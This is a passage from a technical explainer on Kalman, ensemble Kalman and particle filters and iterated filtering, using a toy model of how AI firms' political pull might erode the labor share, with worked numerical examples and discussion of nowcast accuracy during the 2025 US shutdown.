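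The simplest way to store the data is in a table where the modeler adds rows but never changes or deletes them. Each row gives the series, the period it covers, the value, the date and time of publication, and the definition or question wording used. To recreate the data available on a past date, the modeler selects the latest value published by then for each series and period. ALFRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, holds vintages of many US series, and Bańbura and colleagues used it to test their model. Websites with survey results or company usage data often change without notice, so the modeler should save copies.

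Along with the data, the archive needs the model code, the priors, the estimated parameters, any random seeds and the forecasts issued at the time. Charles, Liedo and colleagues describe open-source nowcasting software that lets users save and share models together with data vintages.

### When the data stopped in 2025

The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates productivity from other programs' data, so it had to wait for all of those programs to catch up. Fleming's *U.S. Productivity Growth Rebounds in 2025 Third Quarter* notes that the bureau published the preliminary third-quarter figures on 8 January 2026, about two months late. Some October figures will never exist. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* reports that the survey that measures unemployment did not take place that month,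 and the St. Louis Fed's *Do Government Shutdowns Affect Subsequent Data Revisions?* (2026) reports that the bureau will not publish a consumer price index for October.

Nowcasts of GDP continued with the data that were still available. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model produced an estimate of 3.8% on 7 October from a single new private survey, after which the bank deferred the next update until more monthly data arrived (MishTalk's *GDP for 2025 Q3 May Be Delayed. What Are the Current Estimates?* quotes the notice). By 6 November GDPNow's estimate was 4.0%. *Q3 GDP Tracking* (Calculated Risk, 2025) reported a week later that Bank of America's estimate remained at 2.8% because there had been no data to change it. The official figure was later published as 4.3%, which was 0.3 points above GDPNow's estimate and 1.5 points above Bank of America's. The lack of change in an estimate gave no indication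 of how accurate it was.

A filter's reported uncertainty should grow while no new readings arrive. In the one-variable example, two more months of process noise without a reading would raise the forecast variance from 0.16 to about 0.213 and the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.46. When the late figure arrives, the filter has to apply it to the quarter it describes and then carry the correction forward. If the figure has the same error variance of 0.16 and is 0.6 below the forecast for that quarter, it lowers the current estimate by 0.30 and leaves a standard deviation of 0.37. If the analyst treated the late figure as a reading of the current share, the estimate would fall by 0.34 and its reported standard deviation would be only 0.30.

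A missing quarter does surprisingly little damage to the estimate of $k$, because the next reading contains the accumulated effect of both quarters. In the two-variable model with pull steady at 2, two quarterly readings contribute 50 units of precision. If the first is missing, the second alone contributes

$$\frac{(1.9 \times 2)^2}{0.16 \times (1 + 0.9^2)} \approx 49.9$$

This assumes that all the error is process noise. Errors in the published figures would make the loss larger.

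Data may also disappear for reasons related to what they would have shown. If a company stopped releasing usage data because dependence on its chatbot was rising, a standard filter would treat the gap as uninformative and keep forecasting from the last published figure. The modeler would have to model the decision to publish as part of the observation model, for example by making a missing report more likely when dependence is high.

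### How accurate nowcasts have been

The New York Fed launched its Staff Nowcast in April 2016 and suspended it in September 2021 because the pandemic had made the data too volatile for the model. It resumed the nowcast with a redesigned model in September 2023 and was still publishing estimates in August 2026. The new model, described in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023), allows the volatility of its factors to vary over time, can mark extreme readings as outliers, and adds a COVID factor that operates only from March to September 2020. Its inputs include unit labor cost, one of the two components of the labor share.

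Almuzara and colleagues reran the new model on the data available at each past date. The table shows typical errors for annualized GDP growth, in percentage points, measured against the first official estimate and converted from the paper's mean squared errors.

| Period | Two months before release | One month before | One day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2006 to 2019 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Late 2020 to early 2023 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

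Before the pandemic, the nowcast improved as data came in. Afterwards its typical error more than doubled, and the last month of data did not help. The later period has only ten quarters, and one, the first quarter of 2022, accounts for nearly 40% of the squared error (the nowcast was 4.1% and the first official figure −1.4%). Even so, a constant guess of 3.0%, the average for those quarters, would have done almost as well, although nobody could have known that average in advance.

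The table leaves out the pandemic quarters, where the results are more worrying for a model of unprecedented change. In the rerun, April 2020's employment data sent the nowcast for the second quarter down to −143%. It recovered to a final −36.6%, against an official first estimate of −32.9%. Liberty Street Economics presents this as evidence of the model's flexibility. But the final 68% probability range was only 2.8 points wide, so the outcome fell well outside it. For the third quarter, the nowcast was 8 points too low, with a range 2.7 points wide. The model made these errors even though its designers had already adapted it to the pandemic with hindsight.

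Results since the relaunch have been mixed too. The final nowcast for the first quarter of 2025 was 2.63%, according to MishTalk's *The Initial GDPNow Nowcast for 2025 Q2 is 2.4 Percent*, a blog post that calls the model useless, but GDP fell by 0.6% in the figures Fleming reports. A surge of imports ahead of new tariffs had distorted the data. Much of the surge was gold, which mostly doesn't count as an import in GDP. The Atlanta Fed's *Challenges in forecasting GDP growth last quarter and this quarter* (2025) describes a gold-adjusted version of GDPNow that the bank introduced in March 2025. Before the pandemic, GDPNow had been about as accurate as the consensus of professional forecasters shortly before a release, according to Econbrowser's *Nowcasts of GDP and “Core GDP”* (2025).

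### Why a good nowcast does not give the couplings

A factor model uses correlations between series, whatever their cause. Suppose that a boom in AI investment raised lobbying expenditure and lowered the labor share, and that lobbying had no effect on wages. A factor model could then use the lobbying reports, which arrive first, to nowcast the labor share quite accurately. Yet $k$ would be zero, and limits on lobbying would not help workers. A modeler can't infer the effect of lobbying from the loadings either, because replacing the two factors with different mixtures of them and adjusting the loadings to match gives exactly the same forecasts.

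Learning the labor share five weeks sooner also does little to improve the estimate of $k$, which needs decades of data. Extra indicators would help more by making the labor share itself more certain. If monthly series with independent errors halved the observation error variance, the estimate would need 96 quarters of data instead of the earlier 144.

To estimate $k$, the modeler can keep the treatment of missing data, mixed intervals and revisions but replace the factor equations with the two-variable model's equations for the labor share and political pull. The monthly series should then enter the model directly. Adding a nowcast built from them would count the same data twice. Because $k$ and pull are both unknown and the model contains their product, it is no longer linear, and the ordinary Kalman filter is not exact.

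## Estimating states and coupling strengths together with an ensemble Kalman filter

The ensemble Kalman filter, which Geir Evensen introduced in 1994, runs many copies of the model in parallel and estimates uncertainty from their spread instead of calculating it with a formula. In the two-variable model, each run, or member, has its own values for the lost labor share, political pull and the coupling strength $k$, so multiplying $k$ by pull is no harder than any other forecast step. The correction step still assumes straight-line relationships, which causes some of the method's failures.

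### One cycle of the filter

1. **Draw the ensemble.** Give each member a starting value for the loss $e$, the pull $p$ and the couplings $k$ and $m$, drawn from the priors.
2. **Forecast.** Run every member forward one quarter with its own couplings and its own random process noise. The couplings themselves stay the same.
3. **Predict the readings.** Work out what labor share and lobbying figure each member implies.
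4. **Compute covariances.** Measure across the ensemble how the states and couplings vary with the predicted readings.
5. **Correct.** When the real figures arrive, move every member toward them, then return to step 2.

For a parameter $\theta$, the correction to member $j$ is

$$\theta_j^{\text{new}} = \theta_j + K_\theta\,(y + \varepsilon_j - Hx_j), \qquad K_\theta = P_{\theta x}H^{T}\left(HP_xH^{T} + R\right)^{-1}$$

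Here $x_j$ contains the member's forecast of the states, and the matrix $H$ converts states into readings (the labor share falls by one point for each point of loss, and lobbying rises by $c$ dollars for each unit of pull). The vector $y$ contains the published figures, with the baseline $s_0$ subtracted from the labor share. $P_x$ is the ensemble's covariance matrix for the states, $P_{\theta x}$ contains the covariances between the parameter and the states, and $R$ is the observation error variance. The superscript $T$ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the exponent $-1$ is the matrix version of division. The filter draws a random error $\varepsilon_j$ with variance $R$ separately for each member. It updates the states by the same rule, with $P_x$ in place of $P_{\theta x}$.

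The gain for an unobserved parameter contains its covariance with the states but not its own variance. In *Two-stage filtering for joint state-parameter estimation*, Santitissadeekorn and Jones (2014) point out that, for a given covariance, the filter adjusts the parameter more slowly when the state forecasts are uncertain.

The forecast step creates these covariances. If the modeler draws $k$ independently of $e$, an initial labor share reading would give no information about $k$. After one quarter, members with a high $k$ have lost more labor share, so the filter can use the next reading to correct $k$. The coupling $m$ takes a quarter longer to affect the labor share because it has to change pull first.

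### Three members and one reading

Three members are enough to show the arithmetic, though far too few in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they have $k$ equal to 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18, and that $e$ and $p$ are known, with $p = 2$. The members predict that pull will remove 0.04, 0.20 and 0.36 points from the labor share this quarter. As before, the observed effect is 0.6 points and the noise variance is 0.16.

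The sample variance of $k$ is 0.0064. Its covariance with the predicted effect is $2 \times 0.0064 = 0.0128$, and the variance of the predicted effects is $4 \times 0.0064 = 0.0256$. The gain is therefore

$$K_k = \frac{0.0128}{0.0256 + 0.16} \approx 0.069$$

The average prediction was 0.2, so the innovation is 0.4 and the mean of $k$ moves from 0.10 to $0.10 + 0.069 \times 0.4 \approx 0.128$. The earlier calculation gave 0.14 from the same reading because its prior had a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for these three members.

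If pull had been zero, all three members would have predicted no effect. The covariance and the gain would also have been zero, and $k$ would not have changed, however surprising the reading was.

The random errors $\varepsilon_j$ are added to already noisy data to keep the ensemble's spread from shrinking too much. Without them, every member would move toward the same figure, and the standard deviation of $k$ would fall from 0.08 to 0.069, below the 0.074 given by the Kalman formula. The errors make up the difference on average, but a single update can still leave the spread too small or too large. Errors of +0.3, −0.4 and +0.1 would leave a standard deviation of 0.067, and the same errors with their signs reversed would leave 0.080.

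Deterministic versions avoid this lottery. They move the mean by the usual amount and then shrink every member's distance from the mean by the factor that gives the correct variance, here $\sqrt{0.862} \approx 0.93$:

| $k$ before | Predicted effect | $k$ after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.053 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.128 |
| 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.202 |

*Non-Sequential Ensemble Kalman Filtering using Distributed Arrays* (2023) identifies the random errors as a source of sampling error that hurts small ensembles. *An Explicit Probabilistic Derivation of Inflation in a Scalar Ensemble Kalman Filter* (Popov and Sandu, 2020) analyzes why the versions with random errors do worse in the one-variable case. With thousands of ensemble members, the choice of version hardly matters.

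### How the filter fails

The most common problem in joint estimation is that the parameter's spread collapses. Process noise renews the spread of the labor share and of pull every quarter, but nothing renews the spread of a constant parameter, so each update can only reduce it. Some narrowing is correct. By the earlier calculation, the standard deviation of $k$ should fall from 0.10 to 0.04 in 21 quarters, so an ensemble with a standard deviation of 0.01 by then has collapsed.

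An ensemble that is too narrow gives new data too little weight, and the next update narrows it again. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes how this can continue until the filter stops responding to observations, a problem called filter divergence. When this happens, the innovations keep the same sign while the parameter barely moves. In quarterly data, this pattern can take years to notice. If $k$ were stuck at 0.05 when its true value was 0.15, the forecast effect would be wrong by 0.2 points each quarter against noise of 0.4 points, and the average error would need about 16 quarters to reach two standard errors.

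Small ensembles also produce correlations by chance. For two unrelated quantities, the standard error of the sample correlation is about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, or 0.23 with 20 members and 0.05 with 400. Real correlations may be no larger than this error. In the first example of estimating a coupling, the correlation between the coupling and the labor share was −0.25. With 20 members, the sample correlation would have the wrong sign about one time in seven, and the filter would then move the coupling in the wrong direction.

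Chance correlations also make the ensemble's spread too small for parameters that the data don't inform at all. Suppose a new chance correlation arises each quarter, and forecast variance equals observation error variance. With 20 members, the standard deviation of an irrelevant parameter would shrink by about 40% in ten years. With 400 members, it would shrink by 2 or 3%. An analyst can test for this by adding a dummy parameter that affects nothing and checking whether its spread falls.

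The correction can also push values out of their allowed range, because it adds and subtracts without regard to limits. If the observed effect had been −0.6 instead of 0.6, the member with $k = 0.02$ would have moved to −0.024 (leaving out the random errors), which would mean that political pull raises wages. A modeler may want to allow that, but a negative variance or a labor share above 100% is impossible, and a persistence above 1 would make losses grow even without any contribution from AI firms. These errors are easy to spot because the values are absurd or the program crashes.

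Near the runaway threshold, the filter can misestimate $k$ because it fits a straight line between $k$ and the predicted reading. Suppose the loss starts at 1 point and pull at 0.5 units, $m$ is 0.1, and no figures arrive for ten years. Without process noise, the loss would end at 0.2 points for $k = 0.1$, 1.0 for $k = 0.2$ and 3.5 for $k = 0.3$. If the next reading were a loss of 7 points, the filter would move three members with these values to an average $k$ of 0.49, although the value that produces that loss is about 0.37.

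Over a single quarter, the effect of $k$ on the labor share is exactly proportional to pull, so frequent updates avoid most of this error. The error returns when data are missing, and it shows up as lopsided forecasts, with a few ensemble members far above the rest. In the worst case, members drift so far from the data that their values grow without bound and the filter "blows up", in Santitissadeekorn and Jones's words.

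### Restoring the spread

Inflation artificially widens the ensemble. Multiplicative inflation multiplies the ensemble's variance by a factor slightly above one at each cycle, additive inflation adds noise to each member, and relaxation restores part of the spread that the last update removed. According to *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (2018), relaxation works best in practice, while multiplicative inflation widens the ensemble too much where data are sparse and too little where they are dense.

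For a coupling strength, the cost is that inflation limits how much anyone can ever learn. In the two-variable model with a pull of 2, each quarter adds 25 units of precision. If the filter also inflates the variance of $k$ by 5% every quarter, the precision settles where the gain and the loss balance:

$$\pi = \frac{\pi}{1.05} + 25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = 525$$

That is a standard deviation of 0.044, and further data would not reduce it. An estimate of 0.14 would stay less than one and a half standard deviations below the threshold of 0.2. To bring the standard deviation down to 0.02, the filter could inflate the variance by no more than about 1% a quarter. If no lobbying data arrived and the labor share carried little information about $m$, inflating the variance of $m$ by 5% a quarter would raise its standard deviation by a factor of about 2.7 in ten years, without any change in society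 to justify the increase.

Adaptive methods set the inflation factor from the innovations. With one indicator, a simple estimate is the squared innovation minus $R$, divided by the forecast variance. If $R$ and the forecast variance are both 0.16, an innovation of 0.6 gives a factor of 1.25, and an innovation of 0.3 gives −0.44, which is meaningless. Weather services can average this estimate over thousands of readings at a time, but a filter that gets one labor share figure per quarter would have to average over years.

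Jane Liu and Mike West proposed a more careful way to renew a parameter's values in 2001. Before each forecast, the filter pulls every member slightly toward the ensemble mean $\bar\theta$ and then adds noise:

$$\theta_j^{\text{new}} = a\,\theta_j + (1-a)\,\bar\theta + \eta_j, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\eta_j) = (1-a^2)\,V$$

where $V$ is the current variance of the parameter. The pull toward the mean reduces the variance to $a^2V$ and the noise adds $(1-a^2)V$, so the total is unchanged. With $a = 0.98$, the member at 0.18 in the worked example would move to 0.178 and then receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.016. A plain random walk would add the noise without the shrinkage, and the variance would grow each quarter. *An approach to periodic, time-varying parameter estimation using nonlinear filtering* (2017) warns that the modeler has to choose the size of such noise carefully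 in advance, because the filter can fail when the spread gets too large as well as when it gets too small.

Liu and West's method keeps the ensemble from reusing the same few values, but it can't restore variance that earlier updates wrongly removed. It also depends on the choice of $a$, which Santitissadeekorn and Jones say is usually between 0.95 and 0.99. Its results have been uneven. Stroud, Katzfuss and Wikle (2016), in *A Bayesian adaptive ensemble Kalman filter for sequential state and parameter estimation*, applied it in a particle filter with 10,000 particles to 80 time steps of cloud data. The filter's estimates were far from those of a long benchmark computation, and it greatly understated the uncertainty in them.

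### Localization, and what distance could mean in a society

Weather forecasters suppress chance correlations by assuming that distant places have little effect on each other over a few hours. They multiply each sample covariance by a number between 0 and 1 that falls with distance, so a temperature reading in Lisbon does not change the estimated wind over Tokyo. *A Bayesian Approach to Multivariate Adaptive Localization in Ensemble-Based Data Assimilation* (2018) presents the decline of correlations with distance as a fundamental property of geophysical systems. Nobody has established anything similar for the labor share and political pull.

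Parameters are hard to localize even in physical models, because a single parameter may affect every location. *Localization in Ensemble Kalman inversion* (2022) calls localizing the covariances between parameters and model outputs a non-trivial problem, for which existing guidance is mostly heuristic. *Non-global parameter estimation using local ensemble Kalman filtering* (2013) describes one approach, which is to localize the state updates but not the update of a parameter that applies everywhere. Couplings such as $k$ and $m$ are parameters of this kind.

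A modeler of society could instead measure distance by counting steps in the model's diagram. Since $k$ acts directly on the labor share, its distance from that indicator would be one. Since $m$ affects the labor share only through pull, its distance would be two, and the filter might halve their covariance. But the gradual disempowerment hypothesis depends on indirect effects, and localization by steps would weaken those effects before the data could support them.

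*A data-driven method for improving the correlation estimation* (2016) presents a method that learns from earlier filter runs how to correct the correlations, without needing a distance. But using more ensemble members is simpler for a small model. Localization exists because each run of a weather model takes a lot of computing, whereas an ordinary computer can run the two-variable model 10,000 times in well under a second.

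### Keeping parameters in range

To keep $k$ positive, the filter can estimate its logarithm and convert back after each update. In the earlier case with an observed effect of −0.6, the member at 0.02 would move to about 0.011 instead of −0.024. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the persistence of a lost labor share, the modeler can use the log-odds.

Estimating $\log k$ instead of $k$ assumes that pull always lowers the labor share, so the model excludes a backlash strong enough to cancel or reverse the effect. The relation between $\log k$ and the labor share is also curved, whereas the relation with $k$ was straight. In the worked example, with an observed effect of 0.6 and no random errors, the average $k$ would end at 0.135 instead of 0.128. The highest member would reach 0.226 instead of 0.197, crossing the threshold only because of the transformation.

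### Separate filters for states and parameters

Santitissadeekorn and Jones estimate the parameters with a particle filter instead of a linear correction, and use an ensemble Kalman filter for the states. The particle filter weights each candidate parameter value by how well it predicts the data. In each cycle, it runs the model once for each candidate value, starting from the current best estimate of the states. It then passes the weighted average of the parameters to the ensemble Kalman filter, which updates the states.

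They tested this on the Lorenz-96 model, a standard test problem whose variables imitate weather around a circle of latitude. Their version had 40 variables, 20 of them observed, and two unknown parameters that shaped the forcing. They deliberately started the filters from wrong values, centering the starting distribution for one parameter on 20 when its true value was 40. The two-stage filter used 200 particles and 50 ensemble members. The joint filter, which appends the parameters to the states as above, used 250 members.

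The two-stage filter gave more accurate parameter estimates than the joint filter in all 20 repetitions. When the interval between observations was ten times longer, the joint filter converged slowly to a wrong value. In a second test, the forecast model replaced half of the physics with a straight-line approximation, and the joint filter diverged.

These results probably make joint estimation look worse than it is. In the equations that Santitissadeekorn and Jones give, the joint filter holds each member's parameters constant between updates, while the successful version of the two-stage filter renews them with Liu and West's method. When Santitissadeekorn and Jones held the parameters constant in the two-stage filter, its particles also collapsed. Some of the two-stage filter's advantage may therefore come from renewing the parameters rather than from separating the filters.

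The two-stage filter saves time by passing only averages between its stages. Running every combination of 200 parameter values and 50 state members would take 10,000 model runs per cycle instead of 250. Using only averages is risky when the data support two distinct explanations, because the average of the two may fit neither. Santitissadeekorn and Jones tested the filter only on cases where the forecasts did not split in this way.

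### The nested ensemble filter

*Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models* (Golightly, Heaps and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs a separate ensemble Kalman filter for the states under each candidate parameter value. When a reading arrives, each filter computes how probable it was, and the method uses that probability to adjust the candidate's weight. Once a few candidates hold most of the weight, the method copies the successful ones and proposes a small random change to each copy. To decide whether to accept a change, it reruns that candidate's filter from the first reading. The parameters therefore need no artificial noise, but the reruns take longer as the record grows.

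Golightly and colleagues first tested the filters on a single variable that returns to its average after random shocks, with 50 observations and three unknown parameters. The nested filter used 1,000 candidates with about 100 members each, and the joint filter used 25,000 members, so that both took 40 to 50 seconds. They repeated the test 100 times and compared the results with a long exact computation. The table shows the size of the average error in the estimated logarithm of each parameter.

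| Parameter | Nested filter | Joint filter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of return to the average | 0.004 | 0.086 |
| Average level | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| Size of the random shocks | 0.0003 | 0.89 |

For the first two parameters, the joint filter was off by 9% or less. For the size of the shocks, it was off by a factor of about 2.4. Larger shocks push the variable up as often as down, so their size has almost no covariance with the predicted reading. The gain for that parameter is therefore close to zero, and new readings barely change its estimate. Stroud and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with 20 locations, 100 time steps and 100 ensemble members, where the joint filter extracted almost no information about the variance of the process noise.

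For the two-variable model, this suggests estimating only $k$ and $m$ jointly with the states. They appear in the state equations and shift the forecast in a definite direction, so joint estimation suits them reasonably well, but the variance of the process noise needs another method. With the cloud data, Stroud and colleagues similarly estimated the coefficients that link neighboring locations jointly with the states and used a grid of candidate values for the noise parameters. Their results came close to the benchmark.

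Golightly and colleagues' largest test used a Lorenz-96 model with 10 variables, all observed, and four unknown parameters. The nested filter needed 249 ensemble members per candidate and took 147 minutes. A version with particle filters inside it instead needed 4,762 particles and took 2,737 minutes. These times come from one run of each method. With five variables the nested filter's advantage was smaller, since it took 14 minutes and the particle version took 56.

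Their study of a tree pest, the oak processionary moth, is closer to the societal problem. It used just 12 yearly counts from each of two London parks, and the unknowns included how strongly each park's infestation spread to the other, much as $k$ and $m$ link the labor share and pull. The nested filter finished with 85 members per candidate, while Golightly and colleagues estimated that the ordinary particle version would need about 5,000. The nested filter and a more accurate alternative gave similar answers, which is evidence that the computation worked. The estimated strength of the spread between the parks can't be checked, though, because nobody knows the true value.

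The method is expected to help most when a model has fewer than 10 parameters and more than 10 observed quantities. A model of AI's effects might have six coupling strengths and three observed indicators, so it would meet only the first condition.

### When a simpler filter is enough

Ensemble methods were developed because weather and ocean models have millions of variables and covariance matrices too large to store. A societal model with a dozen variables has a covariance matrix with only 78 distinct entries, which is easy to store.

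The two-variable model doesn't need an ensemble. For fixed values of $k$ and $m$ it is linear with Gaussian noise, so the ordinary Kalman filter gives the exact distribution of the states and the exact probability of each reading. The analyst can try 50 values of $k$ with 50 values of $m$, run 2,500 exact filters and weight each pair by how well it predicted the data. For ten years of quarterly figures, that is 100,000 small updates, which a laptop can do in seconds. Without an ensemble, sampling error can't collapse the spread of the estimates or create chance correlations, and the grid can exclude forbidden values of $k$ and $m$.

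Stroud and colleagues note two limits of the grid. As evidence accumulates, all the weight ends up on a single point, which falsely implies certainty, so the grid spacing has to stay well below the remaining uncertainty. The number of filters also multiplies with each added parameter, so six couplings with 20 values each would require 64 million filters. With that many, it is better to search for the most likely values, as Peterson did, or to use the nested method with exact Kalman filters inside.

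An extended Kalman filter treats $k$ and $m$ as extra states and replaces the nonlinear equations with their tangents at the current estimate. This is adequate when the curvature is small compared with the noise. For example, suppose that $k$ is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, that $p$ is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that their errors are independent. The tangent approximation gives $kp$ a variance of 0.0425, while the exact variance is 0.0450. Once the noise variance of 0.16 is added, the difference is about 1% of the total variance.

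The unscented Kalman filter avoids derivatives. It runs the model from a small set of chosen points, typically nine for two states and two couplings, and computes the new mean and covariance from the results. It usually handles curvature better than the extended filter, with little extra computation. Both filters still summarize their estimates with one mean and one covariance matrix, so neither can represent two separate explanations of the same data.

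The ensemble Kalman filter becomes the practical choice again when the model is a large simulation, such as an economy with thousands of separate households and firms. Such a model has no convenient equations to differentiate, and each run may take minutes. An analyst might then have time to run a few hundred ensemble members, enough to keep chance correlations near 0.05, but not the millions of runs that a nested filter could require.

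## Particle filters and iterated filtering for nonlinear models with few observations

A filter that keeps only a mean and a covariance treats the plausible values of the coupling $k$ as a single cluster, but a model with a threshold can produce two clusters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters react whenever AI firms' pull would take more than 0.5 points off the labor share in one quarter, and that their reaction restores 0.4 points. Pull is 2, and its net effect is an average loss of 0.2 points a quarter. If $k = 0.10$, pull removes 0.2 points and voters don't react. If $k = 0.30$, pull would remove 0.6 points, but the reaction reduces the loss to 0.2. The two values fit equally well, although a society with $k = 0.10$ is stable and one with $k = 0.30$ would become unstable if voters stopped reacting.

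After forty such quarters, with a noise standard deviation of 0.4 points, the data rule out most values between the two. If every $k$ from 0 to 0.4 was equally plausible at the start, only about 3% of the probability remains between 0.15 and 0.25. The distribution of $k$ now has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.11, but a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put 36% of the probability in that range. With $k$ set to the mean, the model also predicts an effect of 0.4 points, twice the observed effect.

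Later data could separate the clusters. If pull fell to 1, voters would have nothing to react to, and the expected effects would be 0.1 points for $k = 0.10$ and 0.3 points for $k = 0.30$. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right value would take about 24 quarters on average. A filter that had already merged the clusters could not make this comparison, because it would no longer contain either value.

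### Propagate, weight, resample

A particle filter represents the estimate by many weighted model runs, called particles, and assumes nothing about the shape they form. Gordon, Salmond and Smith published the basic version, the bootstrap filter, in 1993:

1. **Draw.** Give each particle starting states and couplings from the priors, and give all particles equal weight.
2. **Propagate.** Run every particle forward one quarter with its own couplings and its own random process noise.
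3. **Weight.** When the reading arrives, multiply each particle's weight by the likelihood of the reading under that particle, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. **Resample.** Draw a new set of particles of the same size, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight, and make the weights equal again. Particles with high weights usually get several copies, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

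The three ensemble members from the previous section show the difference from a Kalman correction. Pull is again 2, the observed effect is 0.6 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. A particle that predicts an effect $\hat y_j$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(0.6-\hat y_j)^2}{2 \times 0.4^2}\right)$$

| $k$ | Predicted effect | Relative likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
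| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

The weighted mean is 0.120. The ensemble Kalman filter gave 0.128, mainly because it used the sample variance, which is larger than the variance of three equally weighted points. The particle filter doesn't move the particles, so it needs no straight-line relation between $k$ and the reading and can't push a value out of its allowed range. But it also can't reach values it never drew, so if the true coupling were 0.30, no amount of data would move these three particles there.

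The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted particles the set is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2} = \frac{1}{0.21^2 + 0.33^2 + 0.46^2} \approx 2.7$$

Analysts often resample only when this number falls below a limit, such as half the number of particles, because resampling adds noise. Here, one round of resampling would have an even chance of losing $k = 0.02$, although it still has a fifth of the weight.

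### Why particles run out

If the observed effect had been 3 points instead of 0.6, the particle with $k = 0.18$ would have received 94% of the weight, and the effective sample size would have been 1.1. In this problem, called weight degeneracy, one particle ends up with nearly all the weight, and the filter assigns near certainty to whatever values that particle happens to have.

Using more particles helps, but the number needed can become very large. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (Snyder et al., 2008) simulates a simple case in which every state is independent and has its own noisy reading. With 200 states, the filter needed at least $10^{11}$ particles. The paper also shows theoretically that the required number grows exponentially with the variance of the log likelihood across particles, rather than with the number of states as such, so a filter needs more particles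 for many precise readings than for a few imprecise ones.

For a societal model, the number of couplings matters more than the number of states. Suppose that the states are known, pull is 2, the readings agree with the prior mean and the filter never resamples. If $k$ were the only unknown, 1,000 particles would still be equivalent to about 420 equally weighted ones after forty quarters. With six independent couplings, each equally well informed by its own data, they would be equivalent to about 5. A million particles would raise that to about 5,000, which is feasible for a model this small. *Particle filters optimal proposal and high dimensional systems* notes that all applications up to then had involved systems with few effective dimensions.

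Fixed parameters cause a problem even in one dimension, because all copies of a particle keep the same $k$, so resampling can remove values but never add new ones. Even if the readings carried no information about $k$, a filter that resampled every quarter would reduce 1,000 starting values to fewer than 50 in ten years. Ionides, Bretó and King (2006), in *Inference for nonlinear dynamical systems*, compare this to natural selection without mutation.

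Liu and West's method mutates the parameters but also shrinks them toward their mean. This is risky when the parameters form two clusters, because it pulls both toward the gap between them.

### Ways to estimate fixed parameters

Iterated filtering uses the noise only to search for parameter values. On each pass through the record, the filter slightly perturbs every particle's parameters before each observation. The surviving parameter values become the starting values for the next pass, which uses smaller perturbations. After perhaps a hundred passes, the values gather near the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter values under which the observed record is most probable.

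The method works because each pass multiplies in the same likelihood again, until the prior has little effect. In the example with one reading of 0.6, ordinary updating moves the mean of $k$ from 0.10 to 0.14. If we ignore the perturbations, 96 passes through that reading would move the mean to 0.292, close to the maximum likelihood estimate of $0.6/2 = 0.30$. The standard deviation would fall to 0.02, which earlier took 24 years of data to reach. The final spread therefore does not measure the uncertainty in $k$, which the analyst has to estimate separately.

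The 2006 version combined local estimates from different times into a weighted average after each pass. *Inference for dynamic and latent variable models via iterated, perturbed Bayes maps* (Ionides, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) replaced it with the simpler procedure above and compared the two on a test problem. The data in that problem determined a combination of two parameters well but each parameter poorly, much as labor share data determine $km$ well but $k$ and $m$ poorly. With 100 observations, 100 particles and 100 passes, none of 30 searches with the older version came close to the maximum, because averaging moved them off the narrow, curved ridge where the likelihood was high. Almost all searches with the newer version reached the region of highest likelihood.

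Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo (particle MCMC) gives a full probability distribution over the parameters instead of a single best estimate. It proposes new parameter values and runs a particle filter through the whole record to estimate their likelihood. It then multiplies this likelihood by the prior, and accepts or rejects the new values by comparing the product with that of the current values. After many proposals, the accepted values form a sample from the posterior distribution. Noise in the likelihood estimates slows the method down but doesn't bias the result. In the same test, the chains moved too slowly to reproduce the posterior reliably, even with 100 times the computation.

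SMC squared, which Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos introduced, is also Bayesian but updates as data arrive. It works like the nested ensemble filter in the previous section, except that each candidate set of parameters has its own particle filter instead of an ensemble Kalman filter. It reprocesses all the data so far, using particle MCMC steps, only when too few candidates hold most of the weight.

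| Method | Result | When a new reading arrives | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter with perturbed parameters | Approximate distribution | One update | Simulations too slow to rerun |
| Iterated filtering | Best-fitting values | Rerun the whole record | Comparing models, or many parameters with weak priors |
| Particle MCMC | Full posterior distribution | Rerun the whole record | A few parameters with informative priors |
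| SMC squared | Full posterior distribution after every reading | One update, with occasional reruns | Regular reports from a fast model |

Only the particle filter with perturbed parameters is fully sequential, but this matters less with quarterly data. Iterated filtering with 1,000 particles, 100 passes and forty readings takes 4 million small steps, so an analyst using the two-variable model can rerun it from the start every quarter. Rerunning also makes it easy to use revised figures, whereas a sequential filter's estimates already reflect the old ones.

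Approximate Bayesian computation avoids the likelihood by comparing simulated and real data through summary statistics. Bretó says this is its basic difference from particle MCMC, which uses the full likelihood. Fasiolo, Pya and Wood, in *A Comparison of Inferential Methods for Highly Nonlinear State Space Models*, treat reducing the information in the data as one way to cope with chaotic models, whose extreme sensitivity to small changes can interfere with inference. Forty readings contain little information to begin with, so the full likelihood is preferable wherever the analyst can estimate it.

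### Fifty years of cholera deaths in Bengal

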